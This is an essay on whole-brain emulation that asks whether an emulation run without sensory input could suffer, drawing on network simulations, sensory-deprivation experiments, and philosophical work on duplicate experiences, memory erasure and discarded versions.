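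To see why, suppose that a certain share of the neurons are active at one moment. Each neuron receives spikes from some of them and fires if excitation exceeds inhibition by enough. This gives the share that will be active at the next moment, and repeating the calculation shows whether activity grows, settles down or dies out.

Building on work from the early 1960s, Gewaltig calculated how the share of active neurons changes over time in a network where each neuron has 1,000 excitatory inputs and 250 inhibitory ones. If a neuron needs 100 more excitatory spikes than inhibitory ones to fire, it rarely receives enough at once, and activity always dies out. If it needs only five more, the result depends on how many neurons are active at the start. Activity dies out if fewer than about 0.06% are active. Above that, it can grow and settle at around 11%. If more than half the neurons fire at once,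 inhibition becomes so strong that all activity stops.

The cortical circuit of Potjans and Diesmann is close to the first case. Its published parameters imply that an ordinary excitatory spike raises the voltage by about 0.15 mV, so about 100 would have to arrive together to raise it the 15 mV needed to reach threshold. Most connections of a given kind have similar strengths. The circuit would therefore probably fall silent without its drive, although a living patch of cortex might not.

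Gewaltig then made the connections fewer and much stronger, so that five simultaneous spikes could fire a neuron. He gave the network weak noise for 150 milliseconds and no input after that. It kept firing about 32 times a second until he ended the simulation at 100 seconds. Across many combinations of settings, activity either stopped in less than a tenth of a second or lasted for a very long time, with little in between.

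The most important result for emulation came from the original network with weak connections. After Gewaltig strengthened just 1% of them, the network was still firing, without any input, after 90 seconds. Researchers have proposed that living cortex also has many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. A modeller who gives every synapse roughly the average strength loses the strong ones, and may get a network that goes quiet when its input stops. An emulation with accurate strengths might stay active without input.

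Learning could have the same effect, because it strengthens some synapses. Gewaltig points out that a small change could push an otherwise silent population into sustained activity. A developer might establish that a model is silent without input, then add learning and assume that the model is still silent. Even a short test stimulus could then leave the network active long after the stimulus ended.

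The activity in Gewaltig's simulations differs from that of a living brain. The simulated neurons fired at 20 spikes a second or more, while spontaneous rates in mammals are around 5 to 10. Individual neurons switched between rapid bursts and long gaps, with no obvious pattern across the network. The simulations show that firing can continue without input, which is a much weaker claim than saying that experience can continue.

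### Neurons that turn up their own sensitivity

All these networks have fixed settings, but living neurons adjust theirs. A neuron whose activity stays low tends to become more sensitive. It can strengthen its excitatory synapses by adding receptors, receive less inhibition, or change its ion channels so that it fires more easily. When its activity stays high, it does the reverse. This process, called homeostatic plasticity, keeps neurons within a useful range of activity.

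A rough calculation with the fly neuron shows the effect. Suppose random input keeps g at an average of 3.5 mV, half the level at which a steady input would make the neuron fire. The neuron rarely fires. If it doubles the strength of its synapses, the same input raises average g to 7 mV, and small random variations make it spike repeatedly. Its neighbours have also doubled theirs, so each spike has twice the effect on them. The network can then become very active without any more input than before.

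Strengthening synapses can't start activity in a completely silent network, because synapses only pass on activity that already exists. Shiu and colleagues varied the strength of every synapse in their model by 30% in either direction, and neither change could make an unstimulated neuron fire. A silent network can become active without input only if it has noise to amplify, or neurons that can lower their threshold or raise their resting voltage until they fire on their own. An emulation of a living brain would probably have both, since real neurons are noisy and their excitability changes.

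Models with fixed connections and thresholds cannot adapt. The fly model responds to an hour without input exactly as it does to a second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, modellers can choose between fixed synapses and ones that strengthen or weaken with activity, but a learning rule does not necessarily provide homeostasis. Some learning rules do nothing when neurons are silent, so developers would have to check what theirs does when input falls.

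The length of the run matters too. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* quotes a researcher who says that homeostasis and other mechanisms change how excitable neurons are over periods from hundreds of milliseconds to days. A one-second trial would miss most of these changes. At the speed of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, one simulated day could take a month of computing, while an emulation running at a hundred times natural speed would finish it in less than 15 minutes. The slow effects of missing input may therefore first appear once developers have a model that is both accurate and fast.

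The cost of detailed models may also discourage developers from including these effects. Linssen and Koene describe how activity switches genes on and off in neurons, leading the neurons to form new synapses, remove unused ones and move their receptors. An emulation could omit much of this and still pass a short test of firing rates. It would be less likely to become overexcited without input, but also a less accurate copy of the brain.

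### Bursts and phantom images

Neurons grown in a dish give some idea of what adaptation can do. They receive no signals from senses or other brain regions, and dense cultures of cortical neurons often fire in bursts that sweep through the whole network. This is likely because the neurons have become more sensitive to make up for the missing input, so small chance events can set off the whole network. If this is right, weak stimulation spread over many neurons should reduce the bursts by restoring some of the missing activity and breaking up the synchrony.

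Adding varied input would also help show whether a lack of input caused an emulation's bursts. Developers should repeat the run with a shorter time step too, to rule out the artificial synchrony that a long one causes.

Neurons in a culture come from brain tissue that has been taken apart, and they reconnect without a brain's normal structure. But an emulation would keep its original's wiring, including the traces of everything the original had learned, so extra sensitivity might produce activity more organised than a burst.

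People who lose their sight sometimes see detailed patterns, faces or figures that are not there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. They are usually of sound mind and know that the images aren't real. One explanation is that the visual cortex becomes more excitable when the eyes stop sending signals, and its spontaneous activity then takes the form of things it has learned to recognise. The proposed process is close to the amplification Moravec described, and it requires only neurons that adapt and connections that store past experience.

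A simulated visual system with both features could plausibly do the same. Its neurons would fall quiet, become more sensitive, and then start to fire in combinations that normally go with real images. Someone looking at the recordings might think the model was processing input correctly. They could check by comparing the activity with the input log, since a face represented while the cameras were off came from inside the model.

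Such activity would show that the simulation had produced the patterns behind an image, but not that anyone saw it. It would not show distress either, since some people with Charles Bonnet syndrome find their visions frightening and others get used to them or even enjoy them. A doctor can also explain to these people what is happening, but nobody could explain it to an emulation without any senses.

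### Telling the regimes apart

Sandberg told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic seizure in an emulation would suggest there was probably no consciousness. That is a reasonable first guess about bursts. People usually lose awareness during a seizure that involves both hemispheres, because so many neurons fire together that they can't do much else. But people often stay aware during a seizure that affects only part of the brain, and some remember it clearly.

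The remark therefore applies best to bursts that take over the whole network, and only while they last. If an emulation spends two seconds of every minute in such a burst, the other 58 seconds need a separate assessment. Sandberg's unease about a model that can have seizures also makes sense, because such a network has at least some of the balance between excitation and inhibition that a real brain has and can lose.

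Slow waves are easy to confuse with repeated seizure-like bursts, since both alternate between activity and silence, but the bursts are more intense and more tightly synchronised. To produce slow waves by itself, a model needs some process that makes active neurons tire and then recover. The simplest leaky integrate-and-fire models have no such process, so they may go silent when they lose their input, whereas living cortex would keep producing slow waves.

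Noise-driven and waking-like activity are the hardest to tell apart, because they can have the same firing rates. Developers can save the state, restart the run without the noise and see what activity remains. They can also replace the random spikes with a constant current, or measure the perturbational complexity index.

A run may also move from one regime to another. A network might be silent for the first simulated minute, then become noisy as its neurons adapt, and start to burst some hours later. Developers who look only at the beginning of the log would classify it as silent.

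| Regime | Usual cause | How to recognise it in the logs | What it suggests about experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No drive, and connections too weak to sustain firing | No spikes; voltages settle at rest and stop changing | Very probably none, though integrated information theory does not rule it out on suitable hardware |
| Noise-driven activity | Random spikes or a constant current replace missing regions | Irregular firing that fades when the drive stops; no structured signals in the input | Little in a small random network; uncertain in a faithful brain, where noise might replace arousal signals |
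| Slow waves | Loss of arousal signals, in a model whose neurons tire and recover | Large groups fire and fall silent together about once a second | Absent or reduced experience is likely, but dreaming remains possible |
| Seizure-like bursts | Neurons that have become too sensitive, weak inhibition, or a fault in the model | Many neurons fire almost at once, then stop; varied input or a shorter time step may end it | Probably none during a burst that fills the network; uncertain during local bursts and between bursts |
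| Waking-like activity | A working arousal system, or strong connections and enough drive | Sustained, irregular firing at realistic rates, with a widespread and varied response to a pulse | The strongest reason for concern if the model is a faithful copy; weak evidence if only the firing rates match |

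## How long a mind can go without input before harm begins

If an emulation is conscious during an input-starved run, any harm depends partly on how long the run lasts. A person can spend a minute in a dark, quiet room without harm, but a week there could be terrible. Experiments on isolated volunteers indicate roughly when harm begins. Research on perception addresses how long a brain must run before it experiences anything. A run that stopped before that point could not harm the emulation, however accurate the model was.

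### Days of isolation

In 1951, the psychologist Donald Hebb of McGill University in Montreal got a grant to study monotony, as Scientific American reported in 1957. Bexton, Heron and Scott reported from McGill in 1954 that their volunteers became confused, solved problems less well and often hallucinated.

Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, used nearly the same method. Each student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle. Most wore a translucent mask that let them see the light of a constantly lit lamp but no shapes. Gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and the hum of fans covered outside sounds. The students agreed to stay for three to six days at $20 a day. Nine of the 13 in the main group had hallucinations, which ranged from patches of light to complex scenes.

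Time's *Twilight of the Brain* gives the usual order of events at McGill. The students generally slept for the first few hours, then woke and became more and more restless. They welcomed any interruption and could no longer concentrate. They began to see dots or lines, then more vivid visions as the hours passed. Some stayed for six days, but others gave up the money and left after one. Headaches and trouble with studying sometimes lasted another 24 hours.

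Blindfolding removes only sight, and its effects seem to come more slowly than restlessness did at McGill. In a 2004 report, Merabet and colleagues described blindfolding 13 healthy people for five days. Ten had hallucinations, including spots of light, faces and landscapes, and knew they weren't real. The hallucinations usually began after the first day, according to Merabet and colleagues, but *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder*, a later review, says most started within the first 24 hours. The original report is the better authority, though both suggest the effect takes about a day.

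Some eye patients have reacted worse. Doane describes an 1863 report of at least seven people who became delirious between the second and fourth nights after doctors bandaged their eyes. All were over sixty and all recovered. Age and surgery probably contributed, but surgery can't be the whole explanation, because another doctor's patient became delirious in a dark room before the operation. Low mood may also take days to appear. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, cites evidence of depressive symptoms after a few days or weeks of reduced stimulation or company.

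### Minutes in darkness and silence

Other researchers have found effects much sooner. In 2009, Mason and Brady kept 19 people in total darkness for 15 minutes in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs sound. Afterwards the volunteers reported more distorted perceptions, more paranoia and less pleasure, especially if they were already prone to hallucinations.

The volunteers had a panic button, and Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) suggests that it may have made them anxious. Anxiety makes hallucinations more likely, so the button could have caused some of the effects. A 1964 experiment supports this, because people who had such a button reported many more disturbances, including anxiety.

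In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) repeated the experiment without the button. They chose 18 people who were prone to hallucinations and 18 who were not. Each spent 25 minutes in the chamber and 25 minutes alone in an office, and then answered 48 questions about unusual experiences, scored out of 144. The prone group averaged 37 in ordinary life, 37 in the office and 49 in the chamber. The other group averaged 14, 20 and 27.

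Fifteen people, 11 of them from the prone group, had clear unusual experiences in the chamber, such as hearing music, seeing faces or feeling that they had left their bodies. Nobody asked to leave early, anxiety did not rise significantly and the effects soon passed. The volunteers did not find the experiences especially pleasant, though, and viewed them less positively than people who have similar experiences in everyday life tend to.

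Anxiety still seems to play some part. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015), a follow-up with 46 people, found that more anxious people had a larger increase in unusual experiences, though proneness to hallucinations predicted the increase better. Volunteers in the 2014 study filled in the questionnaire only after leaving the chamber, so the results show that unusual experiences occurred within 25 minutes but not when they began.

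Some people become uncomfortable within minutes if they have nothing to do, even with all their senses. In a 2014 study by Timothy Wilson and his team, 55 students sat alone for 15 minutes and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could give themselves a mild electric shock during this time. They had all tried the shock beforehand, and 76% had said they would pay to avoid it. According to *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, 25 of the students shocked themselves at least once. Most of the 25 did so once or twice, but one did so 190 times.

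Wilson's team concluded that many people find their own company so unpleasant that they prefer a shock. Fox and colleagues disagreed in *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointing out that most students never shocked themselves and that only 17% did so more than twice. Nearly all the students spent nearly all the time just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by how little people enjoyed it, even with time to prepare and choose their topics.

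The shocks are weak evidence of harm. The students who shocked themselves rated the session no more boring and no less enjoyable than those who didn't, so some may have been curious. The study suggests at most that a mind with nothing to do can become restless within 15 minutes.

| Study | What was missing | People | First effects | Signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill experiments (1950s) | Shapes, varied sound and most touch, for up to six days | 13 in Doane's main group | Restlessness after a few hours' sleep, then hallucinations | Some left after one day |
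| Merabet's blindfold study (2004) | Sight, for five days | 13 | Hallucinations, usually after the first day | Not the focus; people knew the images were unreal |
| Mason and Brady (2009) | Light and sound, for 15 minutes | 19 | Distorted perceptions within 15 minutes | More paranoia; anxiety not measured |
| Daniel and colleagues (2014) | Light and sound, for 25 minutes | 36 | Distorted perceptions within 25 minutes | Less pleasure, but no significant rise in anxiety |
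| Wilson's shock study (2014) | Anything to do, for 15 minutes | 55 | 25 people shocked themselves within 15 minutes | Disputed |

Odd perceptions can thus begin within minutes, while clear signs that people want to get out take hours or a day to appear. The two may have different causes. *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions* describes a study in which 45 minutes without light made the visual cortex more excitable, so a weaker magnetic pulse could make people see a flash. This kind of adaptation might produce phantom images in an emulation. But people in the dark chamber noticed distortions sooner than that, and they may have been misreading the faint, random signals that the senses produce even in darkness. An emulation whose neurons could not adapt might therefore still have strange experiences if its input consisted of noise.

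### The shortest possible experience

A very short run might end before the emulation experienced anything. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) argues that the brain analyses visual input unconsciously for up to 400 milliseconds before producing a conscious percept, the finished experience of an object or event. On this account, experience is a series of such percepts rather than a continuous stream.

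Their main evidence is an experiment in which volunteers were shown two pairs of vertical lines in quick succession. In each pair, one line was slightly to the side of the other, and the second pair was shifted in the opposite direction from the first. Both pairs appeared and disappeared within 60 milliseconds, and the volunteers saw only one pair, with a shift that combined the two. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could change which pair had more influence on what they saw, even when it came 400 milliseconds after the lines. The brain was evidently still combining the pairs at that point, so the volunteers could not yet have seen the final image.

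Other estimates are shorter. In *What Happens in a Moment*, Elliott and Giersch (2016) describe earlier research that put a "psychological moment" at 50 to 60 milliseconds, though their own data suggest that the brain handles some events one after another within that interval. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences* explains several illusions about moving objects by assuming moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds.

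Critics doubt that experience comes in separate moments. Fekete and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain continuously combines the input from a short, moving stretch of time. Experience would lag behind the world but never stop and start. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply with an illusion in which two discs flash one after the other in different places and people see a single disc moving. If the stretch of time slid forward smoothly, it would contain only the first disc, then both, then only the second. People should see a still disc, then movement, then another still disc, but they see only the movement.

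Fekete and colleagues also argued that a changing experience needs a changing brain, so one fixed brain state could not produce the experience of a moving ball. Doerig and colleagues answer that a single state can represent an entire movement, just as it can represent a colour. On their view, the experience of motion only seems to take time. This claim is controversial, and someone who rejects it has less reason to accept their model.

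Later work has not settled the dispute. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* reports results that fit a model in which the brain combines information within a time window but not between windows. *Conscious active inference II* notes that a later image can stop people from seeing an earlier one, which is hard to explain if experience closely follows the input. The paper uses this observation to support a contested quantum theory of consciousness, but the observation does not depend on that theory. The psychologist White, quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, doubts that anyone knows what evidence would prove that experience comes in separate frames.

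Even if Herzog and colleagues are right, 400 milliseconds is not a safe length for a run, because it is how long one image took to reach awareness in people who were already awake and presumably aware of other things in the meantime. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot directly measure how long a percept lasts, and they expect simpler processing to finish sooner.

How soon an emulation could have an experience also depends on the state it starts in. If every simulated neuron starts at rest, the network has to build up activity before it can produce a percept, which could easily take several hundred milliseconds. Testers may instead restart the emulation from a state they saved while it was active. That state could include an image the brain had almost finished processing, and the percept might then appear within the first few milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues also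 suggest that a percept might be a stable pattern of activity that the brain settles into. If so, an emulation that restarted in such a pattern could have an experience immediately.

### How test runs compare

The simulated fly nervous system described earlier advances in ticks of 20 milliseconds. One tick is shorter than any of these estimates, so a network started from rest and run for only one tick would be very unlikely to experience anything. The same reasoning doesn't apply to fifty consecutive ticks, which add up to one second of simulated time whether or not testers pause between them.

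Shiu's team ran their fly model for one second at a time. A faithful emulation would have time for two percepts in one second, even if each took 400 milliseconds. It would not have time to become bored, and no experiment in the table found effects anywhere near that soon. But a person can feel terror or pain almost immediately, and even a second of either is bad. The onset times above are therefore useful only if the emulation is reasonably comfortable when the run begins.

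Modellers recommend 15-minute runs for checking the accuracy of a cortical circuit, which is as long as Mason and Brady's sessions in the chamber. A faithful human emulation could realistically experience distorted perceptions before such a run ended. Whether several runs count as one long period depends on whether the emulation starts afresh each time. Runs of a simulated day or more would last at least as long as some McGill students stayed before leaving.

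All these lengths are in simulated time. If an emulation ran at a hundred times natural speed, a developer who went to lunch for an hour would leave it without input for more than four days.

### Why the human figures transfer poorly

Every volunteer in these experiments had much more input than an emulation without sensory channels would have. The McGill students could feel the bed beneath them, their own breathing and their hunger. They ate three meals a day, could smoke a cigarette after each one and could talk to the experimenters through a microphone. Blindfolded participants in a five-day study, described in *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, spent four to six hours a day learning Braille and another two playing games by touch. People in the silent chamber could still feel gravity and the chair.

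An emulation might therefore become distressed much sooner. Phantom limbs are a reason to think so. Doane cites a collection of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93% of which led to phantom sensations, usually immediately. If losing the signals from one arm can have an immediate effect, losing those from the entire body might too. Missing signals from the lungs are a particular worry because people who can't breathe panic quickly, though an emulation might notice nothing unusual.

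The effect might also depend on the emulation's past. Doane describes a study of 24 children in which none of those who lost a limb before age six developed a phantom limb. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an emulation of an infant might react less strongly than an emulation of an adult.

An emulation might also drift into something like sleep. One researcher suggested in 1950 that the part of the cortex that serves a missing limb may partly fall asleep when its input stops. The McGill students also slept at first, but they woke up after a few hours and then became restless. An emulation with a working arousal system might do the same, in which case sleep would only postpone the distress.

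Samson (1966) observed that strong, patternless light or sound seemed to affect people more than darkness and silence did, except in extreme experiments such as John Lilly's, which immersed people in water. One possible reason is that people are more used to darkness and silence. If the same holds for emulations, random spikes fed into the visual system might be harder to bear than no signal. Onset times from dark rooms would then overestimate how long an emulation with background drive in its sensory pathways could run before harm begins.

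The volunteers also knew what was happening. Doane showed them the cubicle beforehand, turned away anyone who doubted they could stand it and told the rest that they could leave. Pollard, Bakker and colleagues point out in *Controlled Sensory Input* that some of the effects may come from the stress of such an unusual situation rather than from the missing input. Since a panic button alone can change what people report, an emulation with no explanation and no way to leave might well react more strongly than people who had both. An emulated adult might remember agreeing to a brain scan, but would not know from that how long the darkness would last.

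Some effects depend on changes in the neurons, so they could come later in an emulation or never appear. Doane describes experiments in which cats' spinal neurons began to overreact within 18 hours after researchers cut the nerve roots that carried sensation from the limbs. An emulation that left out such changes might still feel fear or boredom, which can arise without a change in the neurons' sensitivity.

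A time limit based on these studies would therefore be a guess. The shortest figure comes from 19 people in a dark room, and it measures strange perceptions rather than suffering. The McGill figure of about a day is closer to a measure of suffering, but it comes from paid student volunteers who knew they could leave and thought they could cope. People also differ widely. In the 2014 chamber study, 11 of the 18 people who were prone to hallucinations had clear unusual experiences, compared with four of the other 18. A faithful emulation would presumably inherit this tendency from its original, so a limit that suited one person's emulation might be too long for another's.

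## Whether restarts and copies multiply the harm

A few seconds without input might do an emulation little harm, but developers would need thousands of runs to settle a model's parameters. The total harm depends on whether brief bad experiences add up when nobody remembers them, and on whether two identical runs contain two experiences or one.

### The case of Emma

The closest published case is fictional. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that has already emulated flies, mice and monkeys and now tries to emulate a human. It averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma, and improves her by trial and error. At first her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires, and nobody is sure whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of brain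 activity, she resembles someone who is dreaming or psychotic, with a "fragmented and disjointed stream of consciousness". Coherent thought takes another million years or so. The company then tests her goals. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory so that she can't form plans against it.

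Bradley and Saad, writing about alignment (the effort to make an AI's goals match human values), list ten wrongs in Emma's treatment. Several, such as deceiving her, exploiting her labour and denying her a political voice, apply only to a mind that can think or work. But three could occur in the earliest test runs. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her and that the harm won't mainly be for her benefit. It destroys many versions of her, and it can't justify this as self-defence, because a confused Emma threatens nobody. It also makes her suffer, and Bradley and Saad count distress from confusion and mental impairment as suffering, as well as deliberately inflicted pain.

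The objection to destroying emulations seems weakest for the earliest versions, because it rests on the common belief that killing a person is wrong, and a system without beliefs or desires is hardly a person. Suffering requires much less than personhood does, and a mind too confused to make plans could still be frightened.

### Two experiences or one

Adding up the harm from separate runs assumes that each run contains its own experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or only one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification, and he argues for Duplication.

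Bostrom's first argument is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain gives them no reason to stop. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause additional pain. Bostrom accepts that a supporter of Unification might find a way to avoid this conclusion, but he expects it to be less natural than counting two experiences.

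He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and get 3.1 kelvin instead of the correct 2.7. People can trust their own reading because correct readings are far more common than wrong ones. If identical experiences counted only once, both readings would be about equally common, and a measurement would provide little evidence of the real temperature.

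Finally, Bostrom thinks it would be odd if a brain's ability to produce experience depended on whether a matching brain existed in a distant galaxy or had existed millions of years ago. The same objection applies to restarts, which usually follow one another on the same machine. On Unification, an exact repeat would add no experience because an earlier run had already produced it.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends the opposite answer in *One Self* (1990). He asks readers to imagine lying unconscious beside a duplicate while someone swaps the two bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. He concludes that one person occupies both places and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that the story is equally compatible with two matching streams of experience, however we decide which body belongs to whom.

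Zuboff also compares an experience to a novel, which remains one novel however many copies exist, as Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* explains. The comparison works for the content of an experience, but pain seems more like a reading of a novel than like its text. Two people can each read the same novel, so two identical copies of an emulation could each have their own pain.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, gives a stronger argument for counting the harm once. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) argues that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it shouldn't matter how many machines do the processing or how often. He adds that it is hard even to say how many machines there are, because we can imagine every wire in a computer split lengthwise and describe the computer as two machines doing the same thing.

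Bostrom had already considered a wire split in this way. He thinks the second mind appears once a layer of insulation between the halves lets them respond to different inputs. Drawing an imaginary line along the wire changes nothing, because current blocked in one half could still cross into the other. By this test, hardware that performs each tiny operation twice and merges the results supports one mind, while two separate servers running the same emulation support two. A restart also seems to count as a second experience, since testers could have given the second run different input without affecting the first.

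In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, even on the same computer. This seems more plausible than the idea that a computer can repeat a moment of terror without anyone feeling it the second time.

### How much a copy matters

Even if every copy has its own experiences, the copies might matter less than the same number of different people. Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and has a fatal disease that has spared her brain. Programmers can scan her brain and let her live on in a simulated world. They can run her life many times, or run the lives of many different people once each. Every run of Alice's life is identical, because the simulations are sealed off from the outside world and use the same random numbers.

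Kent describes two views of repeating Alice's life. Under replication futility, living it again adds no value, while under the weaker view, replication inferiority, each repeat adds some value, but less than a different life would. He sees no good reason to treat simultaneous runs differently from successive ones. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people, though he says he has no fully satisfactory answer.

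Every life in Kent's example is worth living, and his intuition seems much weaker when applied to suffering. A billion identical happy lives may look like a wasted opportunity, but a second run of terror is no less terrible because it is identical to the first. Kent says that if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he would feel little more gratitude on learning that other computers would repeat the same year exactly. But a person who learned that their emulation would experience an hour of terror might reasonably care a great deal whether it would happen once or 10,000 times.

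Test runs are also rarely identical. Developers usually restart an emulation because they have changed a parameter or want to try different random numbers. If only exact repeats count as one experience, nearly every run still counts as a separate experience under Unification.

Kent's views about value could apply to more of these runs. He argues that emulations that differ only in the shade of a pixel or very slightly in an emotion should be worth almost the same as identical ones. This depends on how similar the experiences are, which may have little to do with how similar the settings are. Slightly shortening the time step might change nothing that the emulation could notice, while strengthening its synapses could make a quiet network fire constantly.

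Runs without input may be especially alike, since five seconds of empty darkness could feel much the same under thousands of different settings. Kent suggests that lives barely worth living might resemble one another in their drabness. If near-repeats did count for less, each additional run without input could therefore add much less harm. But this would require repetition to reduce the weight of bad experiences as well as good ones, which is doubtful.

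### Ten thousand five-second runs

If developers restart an emulation 10,000 times from the same saved state and run it for five simulated seconds each time without sensory input, the runs total just under 14 hours of simulated time. Computing them would take more than 18 days at the slowest speed of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, or a little over eight minutes at a hundred times natural speed.

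Bostrom and Shulman hold that the speed at which an emulation runs makes no difference to the amount of experience. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open the related question of whether the value of a pleasant or unpleasant experience depends on its objective duration or on how long it seems to last. If it depended on objective duration, developers could reduce an emulation's suffering by running it on a faster computer, even though the emulation would go through exactly the same states. Simulated time therefore seems the better measure.

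How much harm the 10,000 runs cause depends entirely on the assumptions. The last column shows one continuous run of the same total length for comparison.

| Assumption | 10,000 runs of 5 seconds | One run of 50,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every second without input is bad, and the harm adds up | 50,000 bad seconds | 50,000 bad seconds |
| As above, but identical runs count once, and all the runs are identical | 5 bad seconds | 50,000 bad seconds |
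| As above, but only 1,000 runs are exact repeats of earlier ones | 45,000 bad seconds | 50,000 bad seconds |
| Harm begins after 15 minutes of continuous deprivation | None | 49,100 bad seconds |
| Only the sudden loss of the senses is bad | 10,000 shocks | One shock |

The 15 minutes are only an illustration, since nobody knows when harm would begin. The seconds add up to a large harm only if each one is bad, so if five seconds without input feel neutral, 10,000 such runs are no worse than one.

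Simple addition also assumes that every second of isolation is equally bad, whether it comes at the start or in the fourteenth hour. The students at McGill slept first and became restless later, so one long run is probably worse than several short ones of the same total length. But if the main harm is the initial shock of losing every sense, dividing a long test into short ones would make things worse by repeating that shock.

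A short run can still be part of a long deprivation, because the time the emulation spent without input before testers saved it also counts. Suppose testers run an emulation for 20 minutes without input, save it, and restart it from that point 10,000 times for five seconds each. Every run starts with the emulation already 20 minutes into deprivation. If harm begins after 15 minutes, all 50,000 seconds are harmful.

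Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's treatment would need justification even if there were only a 1% chance that she had moral interests comparable to a human's. Much of their argument's strength comes from the scale of the testing. Emma spends about 10 million subjective years being tested while the company refines its control of her goals, and 1% of that is 100,000 years. The same calculation for the 10,000 short runs gives 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, which still matters but would need much less justification.

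### Distress that nobody remembers

After each restart, the emulation doesn't remember earlier runs. *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (Dennett, 1978) discusses an imaginary drug that helps to show whether forgetting distress makes it harmless. In the philosopher William Rapaport's summary on AskPhilosophers (2011), a patient who takes this "amnestic" feels pain but can't show it because they are paralysed, and remembers nothing afterwards. An emulation without a body would be in much the same position if it suffered during a run and the testers then reset it.

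Few people would accept such a drug in place of an anaesthetic. An anaesthetist told Dennett that doctors sometimes give a similar drug, scopolamine, which can cause amnesia, when they suspect that a patient was awake during surgery. If it works, the patient remembers nothing to complain about, but the drug does not change what happened during the operation.

The blog Conscious Entities (2013) presents the opposing argument that someone who has forgotten a pain is in the same state of mind as if they had never felt it, so it makes no sense for them to worry about it now. But the person who makes this argument admits that he would have minded the pain at the time. That is enough for judging a test run, because what matters is whether the emulation suffered during those five seconds, whatever it thinks about them later.

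Erasing memory prevents some further harm. An emulation that remembers nothing can't dread the next run or have nightmares about the last one. But because it experiences every run as its first, it also can't learn that the darkness always ends, or get used to it, whereas a person who has spent an hour in a silent chamber may find the second visit easier.

### Pauses and repeated beginnings

An emulation probably can't feel a pause, and it won't notice it afterwards because it resumes exactly as it was, whereas a person who wakes from a coma may have stiff limbs and weak muscles. A live camera might reveal the pause by showing that the sun had jumped across the sky, but a run without sensory input contains no such clue. So testers who stop a five-second run every 20 simulated milliseconds don't give the emulation hundreds of experiences of being interrupted.

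This assumes that the software saves everything. If it keeps the neurons' voltages but loses spikes travelling between them, the network resumes with a small gap in its activity. The emulation might experience something different after the pause, though it still wouldn't experience the pause.

A restart takes the emulation back to a moment it has already lived through. An emulated adult might remember lying down for a brain scan, then find that it can't see, hear or feel its body. If it were restarted 10,000 times from the same scan, it would go through this 10,000 times, always as if for the first time, whereas a volunteer in an isolation experiment goes through the start of the session once. A five-second run is long enough for the emulation to be startled, even if it is too short for it to work out what has happened.

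Developers can partly control whether the beginning is a shock. A scan of a preserved brain shows its structure but not what its neurons were doing, so modellers have to choose the emulation's starting activity. If every neuron starts at rest, the first seconds might feel more like slowly waking up than suddenly losing every sense. Bradley and Saad's fictional company finds that Emma does office work best when she starts out believing that she has just had a nap and is returning from a nice holiday. Real developers could look for a calm starting state and use it every time, although it might not be calm under different parameters.

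Testers who want another look at a run can read a recording of what each neuron did instead of repeating the run. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* imagines a brain built from such a recording, with neurons that ignore their inputs. The commenter argues that resetting the original brain and giving it the same input should repeat the experience, but it is less clear what happens in the copy. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the copy has no experience, because its parts no longer respond to one another. If so, developers can replay a recording without causing the distress that each rerun may repeat.

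### Discarded versions

If developers try 10,000 versions of an emulation and keep the best one, they discard 9,999. In *From Structure to Self*, published by Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, Koene (2025) calls the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations during model selection a key issue. Koene links it to the problem of personal identity, and says that whether an approach to emulation ensures survival without harm or suffering depends on basic choices in the philosophy of mind.

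For discarded versions, the most important of these choices is how to decide whether two emulations are the same person. If all versions from one scan are the same person, that person loses only five seconds of memory when a version is deleted after five seconds, a very small example of what Sandberg calls a partial death, but each deletion ends a whole life, however brief, if every altered version is someone new.

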